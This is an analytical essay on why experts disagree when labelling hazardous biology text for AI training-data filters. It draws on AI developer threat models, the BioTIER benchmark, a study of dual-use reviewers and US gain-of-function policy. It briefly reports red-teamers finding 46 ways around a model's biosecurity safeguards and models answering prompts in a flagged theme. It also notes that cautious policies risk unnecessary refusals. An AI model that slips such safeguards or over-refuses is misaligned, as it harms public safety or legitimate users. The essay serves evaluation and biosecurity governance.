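Annotating hazardous text raises problems that ordinary annotation does not, and published studies document them unevenly. Amazon's team manually checked more than 2,000 would-be participants against its entry criteria, using a survey that also covered citizenship and military affiliation. The paper lists the qualifications of the experts, who read the finished plans, but mentions no background checks or confidentiality terms for them. It also does not describe the security of the rating platform.

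Researchers often cannot remove the dangerous details from a text before experts review it. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise dangerous biology tasks, 14 experts wrote 107 tasks and reviewed them internally. In the high-risk tasks, only analysis of the attached data revealed the hazard, so a reviewer without the data could not have judged them.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the experts' work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports but share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. A similar arrangement could let outsiders inspect a filter's labels without the company publishing the hazardous documents.

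That outsider may be hard to find, because the same few organisations keep appearing. SecureBio wrote the exam in Meta's report and helped another developer, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), build a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Two of the eight people who wrote the STREAM standard also work at SecureBio. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI designed its biological threat questions and scoring rubrics with Gryphon Scientific because of the firm's national security work with dangerous agents. Gary Ackerman and Brandon Behlendorf of Nemesys co-wrote Amazon's study. They and their colleagues had already proposed, in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (2025), a way to design tests for biological threats. When so few people write the questions, grade the answers and set the standards,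 their blind spots can easily spread from one project to the next.

Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid. In Amazon's study, company staff evaluated a model together with a firm that helped define the criteria and co-wrote the paper. Blinding stops raters from favouring the model in their scores, but it does not prevent bias in decisions about thresholds or how to combine the panels. Gupta and colleagues say they set their criteria in advance, which leaves less room to adjust them to suit the result.

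The experts had a heavy workload. The group sizes imply about 700 plans and at least 2,800 ratings, or roughly 42 per expert. If the same 11 people covered both radiological and nuclear plans, each rated about 62, twice as many as the average chemist or biologist on the panel. Most of these plans aimed to harm at least 100 people. The study does not report how reading them affected the experts or whether the experts had any support. Facilitators checked in with the participants who wrote the plans, but the study does not mention anything similar for the experts.

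Gupta and colleagues do not report the panel's cost, but they list cost and the difficulty of scaling up among the study's limitations. In a much smaller earlier Amazon test, reported in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), three experts scored a model's answers to 120 prompts. Experts also tagged prompts that a model "Definitely Should Not Respond" to. This tag is closer to a hazard label than anything in the 2026 study. The model directly answered 44 of the tagged prompts.

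At the pace of the raters in *SciHazard*, 2,800 ratings would take about 4,100 hours. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* gives the cost and time of expert review as the reason for building an automatic grader for laboratory protocols.

Gupta and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model gives preliminary scores and human experts validate them. They warn that the results would need to be compared carefully with fully human ratings to avoid systematic bias. Experts who see the model's score first may move their own ratings towards it, which is one likely source of bias. To measure this effect, some experts could rate a random share of the items without seeing the model's score.

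## How the assumed attacker changes the label

Amazon's scenarios specified the same attacker for every rater. An annotator working on a pretraining filter may have to imagine the attacker, and her label can depend on whom she imagines, as with the note on moving Substance X.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the system's tests and safeguards, is one of the fuller public accounts of how a developer chose which attackers to assume. ChatGPT agent browses the web and runs code for its user. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as "High" in biological capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could do this. The card's content rules apply to a chatbot's answers rather than training documents, but applying them, like labeling documents, requires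 deciding whom a text would help.

### Two pathways and their critical steps

OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts, including some from SecureBio, to describe who might misuse its models and how. They settled on two pathways. In the first, which defines the High rating, a novice uses the model to acquire or make a known biological threat and deploy it. In the second, the model directly helps an expert create, modify and deploy a known threat. OpenAI added this pathway because the biosecurity experts raised it during the exercise.

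The team then broke a simulated attack with a known respiratory virus into phases and looked for "critical steps". A step is critical if failing at it would seriously slow or deter the attacker, if it is common to several kinds of attacker (states, terrorist groups, lone individuals), and if AI could play a central part in completing it. Semi-critical steps are also common to several kinds of attacker, and AI could help with them, but some attackers can skip them.

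Looking for steps that many attackers share makes the list less dependent on any one attacker. The other two conditions still depend on who the attacker is. A step that stops a novice for months may be routine for a virologist, and a model adds little to what an attacker already knows. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis is sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and plans to revisit them as conditions change, for example if commercial laboratories offer new services. An unchanged document could therefore need a new label.

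OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent gave different results for different users. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version that does not refuse requests. They thought it would substantially help graduate students and researchers from other fields who had laboratory experience, but that less experienced users would still lack practical skills and judgement. In another test, non-specialists took quizzes about two dangerous agents, one quiz with ordinary search tools and one with ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it for one dangerous agent, and 37.8% and 36.9% for the other. The test could detect only a large effect and found none. Both results would make sense if ChatGPT agent mainly helps people who already have some skill. But the experts were giving opinions, and the non-specialists used a pre-release version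 of the product, so safeguards may explain part of the difference.

More recently, OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models (2026) separately for the two kinds of attacker. It used four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to assess help for novices and three tests of biological design to assess help for experts pursuing novel threats. The models exceeded the warning level on three of the novice tests and none of the expert tests. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 and concluded that it could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. An annotator told to imagine "an expert" would therefore still need to know the expert's field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents as actors who may face different obstacles.

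### Three categories of content

From its 2025 threat model, OpenAI derived three main categories of biological content:

| Category | What it covers | Who may receive detailed help |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help with weapons work that is unlikely to have a legitimate use | Nobody |
| High-risk dual-use | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth, stabilisation or deployment of a self-replicating biological agent, including for medicine | Vetted users, under a planned access programme |
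| Low-risk dual-use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work or obtain materials for it | Everyone |

Teran, in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, compares the categories to the red, yellow and green of a traffic light. The assumed attacker matters most at the boundary between yellow and green. The high-risk category covers "any meaningfully uplifting assistance", but the published definition does not specify how skilled the recipient is. An annotator who imagines a novice and one who imagines an expert can therefore both follow the definition faithfully and choose different categories.

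Answers can also break the rules without helping an attacker much. OpenAI tested GPT-5 a month later with the same pathways and categories, and 19 specialists with biology doctorates reported 46 possible ways around its safeguards. Most of the reports included some prohibited material, but OpenAI judged that only three contained specific, actionable information of practical use for developing a weapon.

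To test the model that sorts ChatGPT agent's answers, OpenAI collected borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use, along with harmful answers that an earlier version had missed. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. The card describes the labels as "cross calibrated" but does not explain the procedure or give the number of experts, the number of examples or the rate of agreement. The sorting model caught 83.8% of the content labelled high-risk or weaponization, and 64.7% of its flags matched the labels. OpenAI had deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more hazards. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be cases on which the experts would have disagreed, but outsiders cannot estimate how many without an agreement rate.

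OpenAI says under the heading "Policy Gray Areas" that its boundaries may conflict with expert assessments because experts do not fully agree, particularly on dual-use technologies. This could let some high-risk content through, although OpenAI considers unnecessary refusals more likely because its policy is cautious. It does not say what the experts disagree about, so we cannot tell how often they disagree because they assume different attackers.

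### BioTIER assigns prompts by theme

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, drew the boundaries mainly by subject. Their benchmark, developed at SecureBio, has 542 prompts and tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions while answering harmless ones. The 249 prompts in the "catastrophe avoidance" set cover narrow subjects that models should refuse to discuss with almost anyone. Models should answer another 149, under "biomedical DURC", only for verified scientists. They should always answer the remaining 144, under "related biology", though many of these were deliberately written to be close to the boundary. Marshall and colleagues also recommend removing the catastrophe-avoidance material from pretraining data, so their scheme is directly relevant to filters.

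The sets were first defined by potential impact, potential for misuse and scientific need, and then themes were listed within each set. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. A separate field records the presumed skill of the person asking as low, medium or high. The published examples from the catastrophe-avoidance set include all three levels, so a prompt can belong there whether a beginner or a specialist seems to be asking.

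Labelling by theme reduces one source of disagreement, because two annotators who imagine different attackers can still choose the same set if they recognise the same theme. But someone already made an assumption about attackers when deciding which themes were dangerous. Labelling by theme also has the weakness of the WMDP paper collections, since a useful document and a useless one on the same subject can get the same label.

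Marshall and colleagues do not report how often experts disagreed or how many prompts reviewers rejected or moved to another set. They acknowledge that experts judged risk thresholds subjectively and that edge cases may remain. One result might reflect disagreement outside the team. Most of the 52 models they tested answered every prompt in one catastrophe-avoidance theme, and even the four models that refused most often answered up to 83% of those prompts. Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot in the models' safeguards, but other developers may not consider it dangerous enough to refuse. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the paper withholds the theme's name for safety.

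SecureBio's experts contributed to OpenAI's threat model, yet the two schemes would place some material differently. OpenAI has not sorted BioTIER's themes, so its column below applies the published definitions:

| Material | OpenAI's 2025 categories | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed work on how viruses evade immunity or enter new hosts | Usually high-risk dual-use | Catastrophe avoidance |
| Early steps towards "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules | Unclear | Catastrophe avoidance |
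| Design of more potent toxins | Unclear unless the purpose is plainly a weapon | Biomedical DURC |
| Templates for laboratory safety paperwork | Unclear | Biomedical DURC |
| Diplomatic history of biological weapons | Low-risk dual-use | Related biology |

The work on immunity and hosts matters most for a filter. Under OpenAI's scheme, a vetted vaccine researcher could get detailed help with it, while BioTIER's recommendation would remove it from the training data.

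Assumptions about the attack may explain two of the unclear cases. Both of OpenAI's pathways involve known threats, and nobody has yet built a mirror organism. Safety paperwork is on BioTIER's list because it might help someone obtain controlled materials. That would matter to an outsider trying to look legitimate, but a scientist at an established laboratory already has the forms. Toxins are unclear because of the wording, since the high-risk category covers only agents that replicate themselves, which toxins do not. OpenAI says the three categories are only the most important parts of its taxonomy, so the full version may cover toxins.

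### One review article, several attackers

A hypothetical review article on growing a hazardous organism compares the published methods and identifies those that other laboratories could not reproduce. This would save a trained worker a month of failed attempts, but it would not help a novice, who cannot carry out any of the methods.

| Assumed attacker | What the article is worth to him | Label |
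|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | Nothing | Not hazardous |
| Novice who trains for a year first | Nothing now, perhaps a month later | Disputed |
| Trained worker with a laboratory | A month | Hazardous |
| State programme with specialists on Organism Y | Very little | Probably not hazardous |

In OpenAI's terms, an annotator who imagines the novice finds no meaningful help in the article and labels it low-risk, while a colleague who imagines the trained worker labels it high-risk. Under BioTIER, the label would depend on the theme that covers growing Organism Y, and both annotators could reach it without discussing attackers.

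Annotators who imagine a more skilled attacker may flag different documents without flagging more of them. A beginner's guide to laboratory technique could help a novice a great deal but contain nothing new for a trained worker. In the earlier example, annotators A and B each flagged 20 of 1,000 documents and agreed on 10. A might have imagined a novice and flagged ten beginner's guides that B did not, while B imagined a trained worker and flagged ten specialist reviews that A did not. Their kappa would be just as low, even though neither had misread a document. A developer could discover this by reading the 20 disputed documents, because careless mistakes would be unlikely to divide so neatly by type.

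When labeling for a training-data filter, the annotator also has to consider that the attacker may never see the article. The attacker may instead ask a model that was trained on it, and the model could explain the recommended method in simpler terms. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, so the article might remain useless to a complete novice, but the annotator can't conclude this just because a novice couldn't follow the article.

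### What a rubric can settle

A single sentence in the rubric could resolve the conflict over the article:

> Mark a document hazardous if a model trained on it could save a trained biologist with an ordinary laboratory at least two weeks' work on growing a dangerous organism, even if it would not help anyone less skilled.

Both annotators would now mark the article hazardous because the sentence specifies the attacker, his equipment and how much help counts. That sentence does not cover the beginner's guide, which needs its own. A developer could also ask for two labels on every document, one for a novice and one for a trained worker, and keep both. BioTIER's skill field is less informative here because it describes the person asking, not how much the answer would help people at each skill level.

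Recording a label for each of the two attackers postpones the choice between them, but a filter eventually has to keep or remove each document. A chatbot can respond differently to different users. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Pretraining happens before the developer knows who the users will be, so removing a document leaves the model with less information for everyone.

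The annotators may still object that the rubric names the wrong attacker. For each kind of attacker, the risk that the article adds is roughly:

added risk = chance that he tries × (chance of success with the text − chance of success without it)

A document's total added risk is the sum of the risks it adds through each kind of attacker. Suppose two experts, A and B, agree that an article raises a trained worker's chance of success by one percentage point and doesn't change a novice's. A believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a trained worker will try, while B believes it is 1 in 100. A's estimate of the added risk is then one in a million per year, and B's is one in 10,000. If the developer removes anything that adds a risk of more than one in 100,000 per year, A would keep the article and B would remove it.

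The annotators accept the same limit here, so their disagreement does not come from risk tolerance. They also agree about the article, and rereading it would not help because it contains no evidence about how many trained people want to attack. Their reading of a document can inform the part of the formula in brackets. For the chance that someone tries, the developer can set one estimate for the whole project, perhaps with help from a forecasting panel, instead of leaving each annotator to supply her own.

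## Eighteen dual-use reviewers judge the same four projects

Invented articles can only illustrate why experts disagree. To measure how often they do, Greene and colleagues had 18 experienced dual-use reviewers and 49 students assess the same four projects between July and November 2021.

The projects were real entries to iGEM, an annual competition in which teams of students, mostly undergraduates, spend a summer engineering organisms. A separate group of experts had helped pick four that raised enough concern to deserve review and seemed likely to get different ratings.

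| Project | Aim | Concern | Experts who endorsed stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Use insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria | Someone might spread harmful viruses in a similar way | 2 of 8 |
| Non-canonical amino acids | Build proteins from unusual components | New toxins, or DNA orders that safety screening would miss | None |
| Immune escape | Make a fungus better at killing cockroaches | The same methods might make other pathogens more dangerous | None |
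| Psilocybin | Produce the hallucinogen cheaply for medical research | Theft, crime and harm to users | 1 of 8 |

Reviewers read a four-to-eight-page packet on each project, condensed from the team's safety form. The packets left out the team's name and iGEM's view of the risk. Reviewers then answered questions about possible harms and benefits, adapted from US government guidance on DURC, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. Finally, they considered eight ways of managing the risk, from extra training to stopping the project. iGEM (2021) told volunteers to expect about 4.5 hours' work for all four projects. Experts reviewed two projects on average, so each project received 8 to 11 expert ratings.

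Reading a short packet is much like reading a document for a filter, but the reviewers were judging whole projects. A high rating for the psilocybin project could reflect a reviewer's worry that someone would steal the drug from the laboratory, which has nothing to do with whether the text is dangerous.

### How far the ratings spread

The experts all read the same pages and answered the same questions, but their ratings of two projects covered four of the five points on the scale. Three projects had statistically indistinguishable average ratings, so a cut-off based on the average could not have separated them reliably.

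The fourth project, immune escape, got the lowest ratings, with an expert average of 1.6, yet iGEM regards it as a near miss. The team had designed a way to stop the fungus from spreading outdoors but had not addressed dual use, and iGEM added new policies on such work the following year. The reviewers were not necessarily wrong, because "near miss" may describe a failure of oversight more than the size of the danger. Still, a low average rating should give a developer little reassurance.

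Before they saw any project, the experts also estimated how much of today's synthetic biology research "has the potential to be DURC". Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%, although they all had the government's definition in front of them. The experts' average was 46% and the students' was 48%, but the experts' estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points compared with 23 for the students. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of such projects have little or no DURC potential.

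The question's wording may explain some of this spread. Research with the "potential to be DURC" could mean work that meets the official definition, or any work that might conceivably meet it one day. Someone who read the question the second way could defend an answer of 100%.

The experts agreed much more about synthetic biologists' attitudes to risk. According to the response counts that Greene and colleagues published, 15 of 17 experts thought synthetic biologists were at least slightly too careless, and none thought they were too cautious. So people can agree that a field needs more care and still disagree about which projects need it.

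### What expertise changed

Sixteen of the 18 experts had at least a master's degree, compared with 10 of the 49 students, and the experts knew the concept of DURC much better. Greene and colleagues expected this shared knowledge to bring the experts' ratings closer together, but found no evidence that they varied less than the students' ratings. Cultural differences were another possible reason to expect more variation among the students, who came from every inhabited continent except Australia, while the experts all came from the United States, Canada or Europe. The study had so few experts per project, though, that it could have missed a moderate difference in variation.

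Experts rated the projects as less risky than students did, with an average of 2.32 compared with 2.93, and endorsed fewer of the eight management strategies, averaging 2.43 compared with 3.61. Much of the gap in risk came from the psilocybin project (1.80 against 3.50), perhaps because of the unclear instructions mentioned earlier. Experts were also less excited about the projects, and Greene and colleagues suggest that this may be because they have seen promising ideas fail more often. If so, an expert labelling documents would need to be careful about discounting them for the same reason, because the write-up of a failed experiment can still give somebody a dangerous idea.

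Students and experts reported understanding the projects equally well, and were about equally confident in their ratings. A developer therefore can't assume that the most confident annotators are the most expert.

Larger studies of grant review also give little reason to expect specialists to agree more, although grant reviewers judge a proposal's quality, not its danger. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed nearly 100,000 reviews for four Norwegian funders. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This was perhaps because the specialists noticed more to argue about, or because funders sent them the most complex applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* likewise found that pairs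 of reviewers with more expertise agreed no better on which applications deserved money.

Experts sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports high agreement among expert reviewers of European research proposals, even before the reviewers met to discuss them. It suggests this may be partly because the proposals were generally good. If most proposals are good, reviewers can agree by giving nearly all of them high scores, much as annotators can agree by passing nearly every document.

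### Agreement on what to do

For each management strategy, reviewers chose one of four answers: it was not necessary, the team could consider it, the team should seriously consider it, or the team should not continue without it. Greene and colleagues counted the last two as endorsing the strategy. On average, two randomly chosen reviewers of the same project agreed on 60% of the strategies, or about five of the eight.

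That is hardly better than chance. Experts endorsed 2.43 strategies out of 8, or about 30%. If they had picked that share at random, two of them would have agreed this often:

0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58

Putting 60% and 58% into the formula for kappa gives about 0.05. This is a rough calculation from rates pooled across all the projects and strategies, and Greene and colleagues do not report the comparison.

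Even the extra two percentage points may only reflect a general reluctance to interfere. Experts agreed 81% of the time about whether to modify or stop a project, mostly because few of them wanted to do either. They agreed 53% of the time about the other six strategies. Experts choosing at random could agree this often if they endorsed modifying or stopping a project about 11% of the time and the other six strategies about 37% of the time.

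Each expert may still have had good reasons, and they nearly agreed on some points. For example, more than 80% of recommendations on the psilocybin project favoured tighter security. But overall, one expert's recommendation was little help in predicting another's.

Merging the answers also obscures how far apart the experts' views were. Two experts count as disagreeing if one thought the team "could consider" a strategy and the other thought it should "seriously consider" it, although their views are close. They count as agreeing if one chose "seriously consider" and the other would have halted the project without the strategy. Greene and colleagues published the survey responses as *Greene et al. 2025 data* (2025), so someone could recalculate agreement with partial credit for neighbouring answers.

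The experts' most popular strategy was a plan for communicating the results responsibly, which could include redacting specific information. This is the closest the study comes to the question of whether a text should be withheld, but redaction can remove a single paragraph, while the filters described earlier remove whole documents.

### A committee with no dissenter

Under the US DURC policies, research institutions had to review projects in committees of at least five people. Greene and colleagues worked out how often such a committee would lack anyone who wanted to stop a project. If 2 of 8 experts hold that view, each randomly chosen member has a 6 in 8 chance of not holding it, so the chance that all five members lack it is:

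(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 23.7%

For the psilocybin project, where 1 of 8 experts endorsed stopping, the figure is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or 51.3%. The same assumptions also give the chance that a committee starts with a majority in favour of stopping:

| Share of experts who endorse stopping | Committees with no such member | Committees with at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 23.7% | 10.4% |
| 1 of 8 | 51.3% | 1.6% |

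The insect project could therefore go to a committee where nobody would suggest stopping it or, less often, to one where most members already favoured stopping it. Greene and colleagues add that when everyone agrees at the start, discussion tends to make the group more certain. They also mention anecdotal reports that real committees approve almost everything.

The percentages are very imprecise because the panel had only eight experts. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who would endorse stopping the insect project runs from 3% to 65%, so the chance of a committee with no dissenter could be anywhere from 85% to less than 1%. The results for the two projects that nobody wanted to stop are also uncertain. If 10% of all experts would have stopped one of them, a panel of eight would still have a 43% chance of including none of those experts. The study's own panels could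 therefore have missed a minority view, as Greene and colleagues fear committees do.

Their calculation also counts the dissenters as people who would want to stop the project, but some may only have thought that the team should seriously consider stopping. Institutions also don't choose committee members at random. A university that recruits people with different backgrounds should miss fewer minority views than the formula implies, and one that recruits from a single department would probably miss more. Nobody knows whether the dissenters were right. If the insect project was safe enough to continue, a committee without them would have reached the correct decision more easily.

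The problem is worse for document labelling, which usually relies on two or three annotators instead of a committee. If a quarter of qualified experts would flag a document, two randomly chosen annotators would both pass it 56% of the time, and three would all pass it 42% of the time. A developer would need 11 annotators to have at least a 95% chance of including one who would flag it. Paying 11 experts to read every document is unrealistic, but a developer could use larger panels on a sample of difficult documents to learn which concerns smaller panels miss.

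### Whether discussion would have helped

Greene and colleagues give several reasons why their study may overstate disagreement in real reviews, including that the projects were borderline by design. The competition's rules keep out the most dangerous work, and the pilot had removed projects that raised little concern. Experts would surely agree more often on a collection that included a harmless baking experiment and an obvious weapons project. Most training text is harmless, so raw agreement in a labelling project should be well above 60%. But developers don't need experts to recognise plainly harmless text, and the study is a better guide to the documents for which expert judgement matters.

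The reviewers also could not ask the student teams about their plans, as a real committee could, and several wrote that they lacked the information to judge a project. Annotators usually have only the document, so in this respect the study is closer to labelling than to the committee work it was meant to inform.

The reviewers also worked alone, and Greene and colleagues expect groups to vary less because members can pool what they know. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment in which four mock panels of the US National Institutes of Health scored grant applications drawn from a common set of 25. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

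Part of the reason may be that members told each other what a given score should mean, and each panel settled on its own standard. Panels that spent more time discussing what scores meant converged more, but a correlation across only four panels is weak evidence. Discussion may also change few funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moved only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

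If dual-use reviewers behave like grant reviewers, a developer who lets annotators talk before they record their labels could get a high alpha that another team of equally good experts would not reproduce. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that agreement after discussion can come from deference to authority or groupthink. Annotators can still discuss difficult documents, but they should record their independent labels first.

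### Proposals for reducing disagreement

Greene and colleagues propose many remedies but tested none. They came closest with the questions they had adapted from government guidance. Students rated each project straight after reading the packet and again after working through the questions, and the average rating hardly changed. This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes a longer form will produce better judgements. But some students could have raised their ratings while others lowered them, and students may have been reluctant to change a rating they had already given. The experts gave only one overall risk rating per project, so the study cannot show whether the questions brought their ratings closer together.

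Some of the proposals would give reviewers more facts in common. A form could include how often similar projects succeed, what each safeguard costs, and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse a technique. The estimate of skilled people would help annotators who picture different attackers. Greene and colleagues also suggest setting default rules where reviewers nearly agree, such as stricter security for any project that makes psychoactive compounds, so that reviewers can spend their time on harder questions. A default rule hides any later change in expert opinion, so a developer who adopted one would need to review it occasionally.

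For group meetings, they recommend that members think privately and then share their views in full before any debate. Research on group decisions in other fields supports this, and methods such as Delphi add more structure to the same approach.

Other remedies deal with values, such as setting a common limit on acceptable risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes a very low level of risk that virtually everyone would accept, then requires whatever safeguards bring the risk below it. Greene and colleagues think regulators could do something similar for dual-use research, though they admit misuse is much harder to model than a reactor accident because it may depend on what malicious people decide to do. A common limit would at least show whether two reviewers disagree about the size of a risk or about how much risk to accept.

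Some disagreements would matter less if safeguards were less burdensome. If protecting against a harm takes almost no money or effort, reviewers don't have to agree on how likely it is. Similarly, a filter's developer could remove disputed documents that add little to the model's useful knowledge, and save the experts' time for those that add a lot.

Greene and colleagues also suggest that less experienced reviewers might do simple triage. The students' higher risk ratings suggest that they would send plenty of material on to experts, but the study included no clearly dangerous project, so it can't show whether students would recognise one.

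Training alone may not achieve much, judging by the Norwegian grant data. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, such as being strict or lenient. Much more came from the application itself and from how a particular reviewer reacted to it. They expect clearer criteria, better examples and more time per review to help more than calibration exercises, though the improvements would be small. Reviewers with greater responsibility for assessing an application in depth disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members.

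## Research review committees that reach different decisions

The 18 reviewers in that experiment worked alone and judged student projects. When American scientists seek federal funding for risky biology, their institution may have to submit the plan to a committee, and a committee elsewhere may treat a similar plan differently. These committees judge research rather than texts, but like annotators, they have to decide whether a case falls under a definition that leaves a lot to their judgement.

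### Who reviews a project

The official name for such a committee is an institutional review entity. Under the rules the United States Government issued in July 2026, it needs at least five members who know enough about the life sciences to review research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. The government encourages institutions to add local residents and members of the laboratory safety committee. Nobody may review a project in which they have a conflict of interest.

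The lead researcher judges the project first and has to state her conclusion in writing. If she thinks the work might meet the definition, she and the committee prepare an initial analysis of its risks and benefits before she applies for funding. If a federal agency is interested, the researcher and the committee add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A single national panel then advises the agency on whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government no longer funds. If the project goes ahead, the committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

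When a researcher decides not to flag a project, her institution has to certify that decision, the agency checks it, and the national panel may audit up to 25% of such decisions each year. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. That risk gives people a reason to flag doubtful projects, but flagging one means extra paperwork and a national review that can take 90 days. Two institutions could easily respond to these pressures differently.

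The national panel also draws on a wider range of expertise. Members of the local committee need a background in the life sciences, while the panel must also cover fields such as law enforcement, national security and ethics. This difference in expertise may sometimes lead the two levels of review to disagree, since scientists and security specialists in Amazon's study gave very different estimates for the same biological attack plans.

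### From lists to judgement

Earlier American policies, issued in 2012 and 2014, relied more on lists. They covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment. The 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded, and the 2014 policy gave institutions and their committees a formal role. If a project involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment, reviewers then had to make a harder judgment about whether they could "reasonably anticipate" that it would produce something that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

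Two committees will rarely disagree about whether an organism is on a list, but the list can cover too little or too much. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) found that the official definition missed concerns in newer fields, such as genome editing, and might restrict work on listed pathogens more than security required. A filter's word list is also consistent, but it passes a dangerous document that uses none of its terms and flags a harmless one that uses several.

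The phrase "reasonably anticipated" was also unclear. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised a related framework for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens because it gave funding agencies no standard for interpreting the phrase. The 2024 policy set a standard of "non-trivial likelihood". It would also have sent more studies to special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus and told the *New York Times* that it was a lot clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

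The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potential dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time that some experts thought the order's wording was vague and too broad.

The rules that followed in July 2026 dropped the list of agents but kept a list of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible. If one of these outcomes could have serious consequences for society, what happens to a project depends largely on how likely reviewers think the outcome is:

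| Likelihood of the outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Technically possible, but highly unlikely | No special review |
| Non-trivial | Local and national review |
| Substantial risk | No federal funding |

The policy does not put numbers on these phrases or define "substantial risk". Suppose every member of a committee agrees that an experiment has a 10% chance of making Organism Y resistant to a useful drug. One member might call 10% "non-trivial" and send the project for review, while another might call it "substantial" and conclude that the government cannot fund it.

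The policy also contradicts itself. It allows funding for "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research after a national review, which requires a risk mitigation plan. But under its definitions section, such a plan is not a way to allow this research. A committee that read only the definitions could reasonably conclude that it could not approve the research.

Supporters of the new approach accept some vagueness in exchange for flexibility. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case oversight of the grey areas because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do. Lipsitch was less enthusiastic about this policy than about the 2024 one. In remarks in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials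 implement it.

### How much committees differ

No published study appears to have sent the same project to committees at several institutions and compared their decisions. The closest measured evidence is about which projects get reviewed at all.

In a survey of 541 biosafety and biosecurity professionals in March and April 2024, about 52% of those at universities and colleges said their workplaces reviewed experiments that the 2014 policy did not cover, compared with 28% at commercial organisations. The answers varied even more with the size of the biosafety and biosecurity team. Only 20% said yes where one person did this work, compared with 66% where four people did and 56% where five or more did. The same experiment outside the policy could therefore be reviewed at one institution and not at another.

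These figures are based on only about 300 answers, and some respondents may have worked at the same institution. Institutions with larger teams were also more likely to do dual-use research, so they may have had better reason to look beyond the official lists. Funding probably matters too. Respondents at universities and colleges rated financial support for dual-use oversight at 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.9 for the legally binding controls on dangerous agents.

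In explaining why decisions were inconsistent, the National Academies committee found that institutions had no way to share good practice in dual-use oversight and no opportunity for high-level consultation. Detailed reviews of whether to publish something were rare, so there were few precedents to share. The committee also thought experts had "fundamentally divergent views" about the biosecurity threat, which would make agreement difficult even with better procedures. It relied on expert presentations, commissioned papers and its own deliberations, and did not measure how often decisions differed.

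Journals had no shared policy either, and editors had no systematic way to ask government experts about a worrying manuscript. The 2026 rules suggest, but do not require, that publishers consider setting up their own review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research. One journal could therefore send a paper to security specialists while another gives it ordinary peer review. Even a single body can change its mind about a paper, as the US biosecurity board did over two bird flu studies in 2012.

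### The 2025 review of NIH grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had to apply the executive order before the new rules existed. Two days after the order, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH asked everyone it funded to make the first check by looking for potential dangerous gain-of-function work in their own projects. A second notice, on 18 June, defined the category as research on a disease-causing agent or toxin that enhances its pathogenicity or transmissibility, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Researchers had until the end of the month to report whether their grants complied, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

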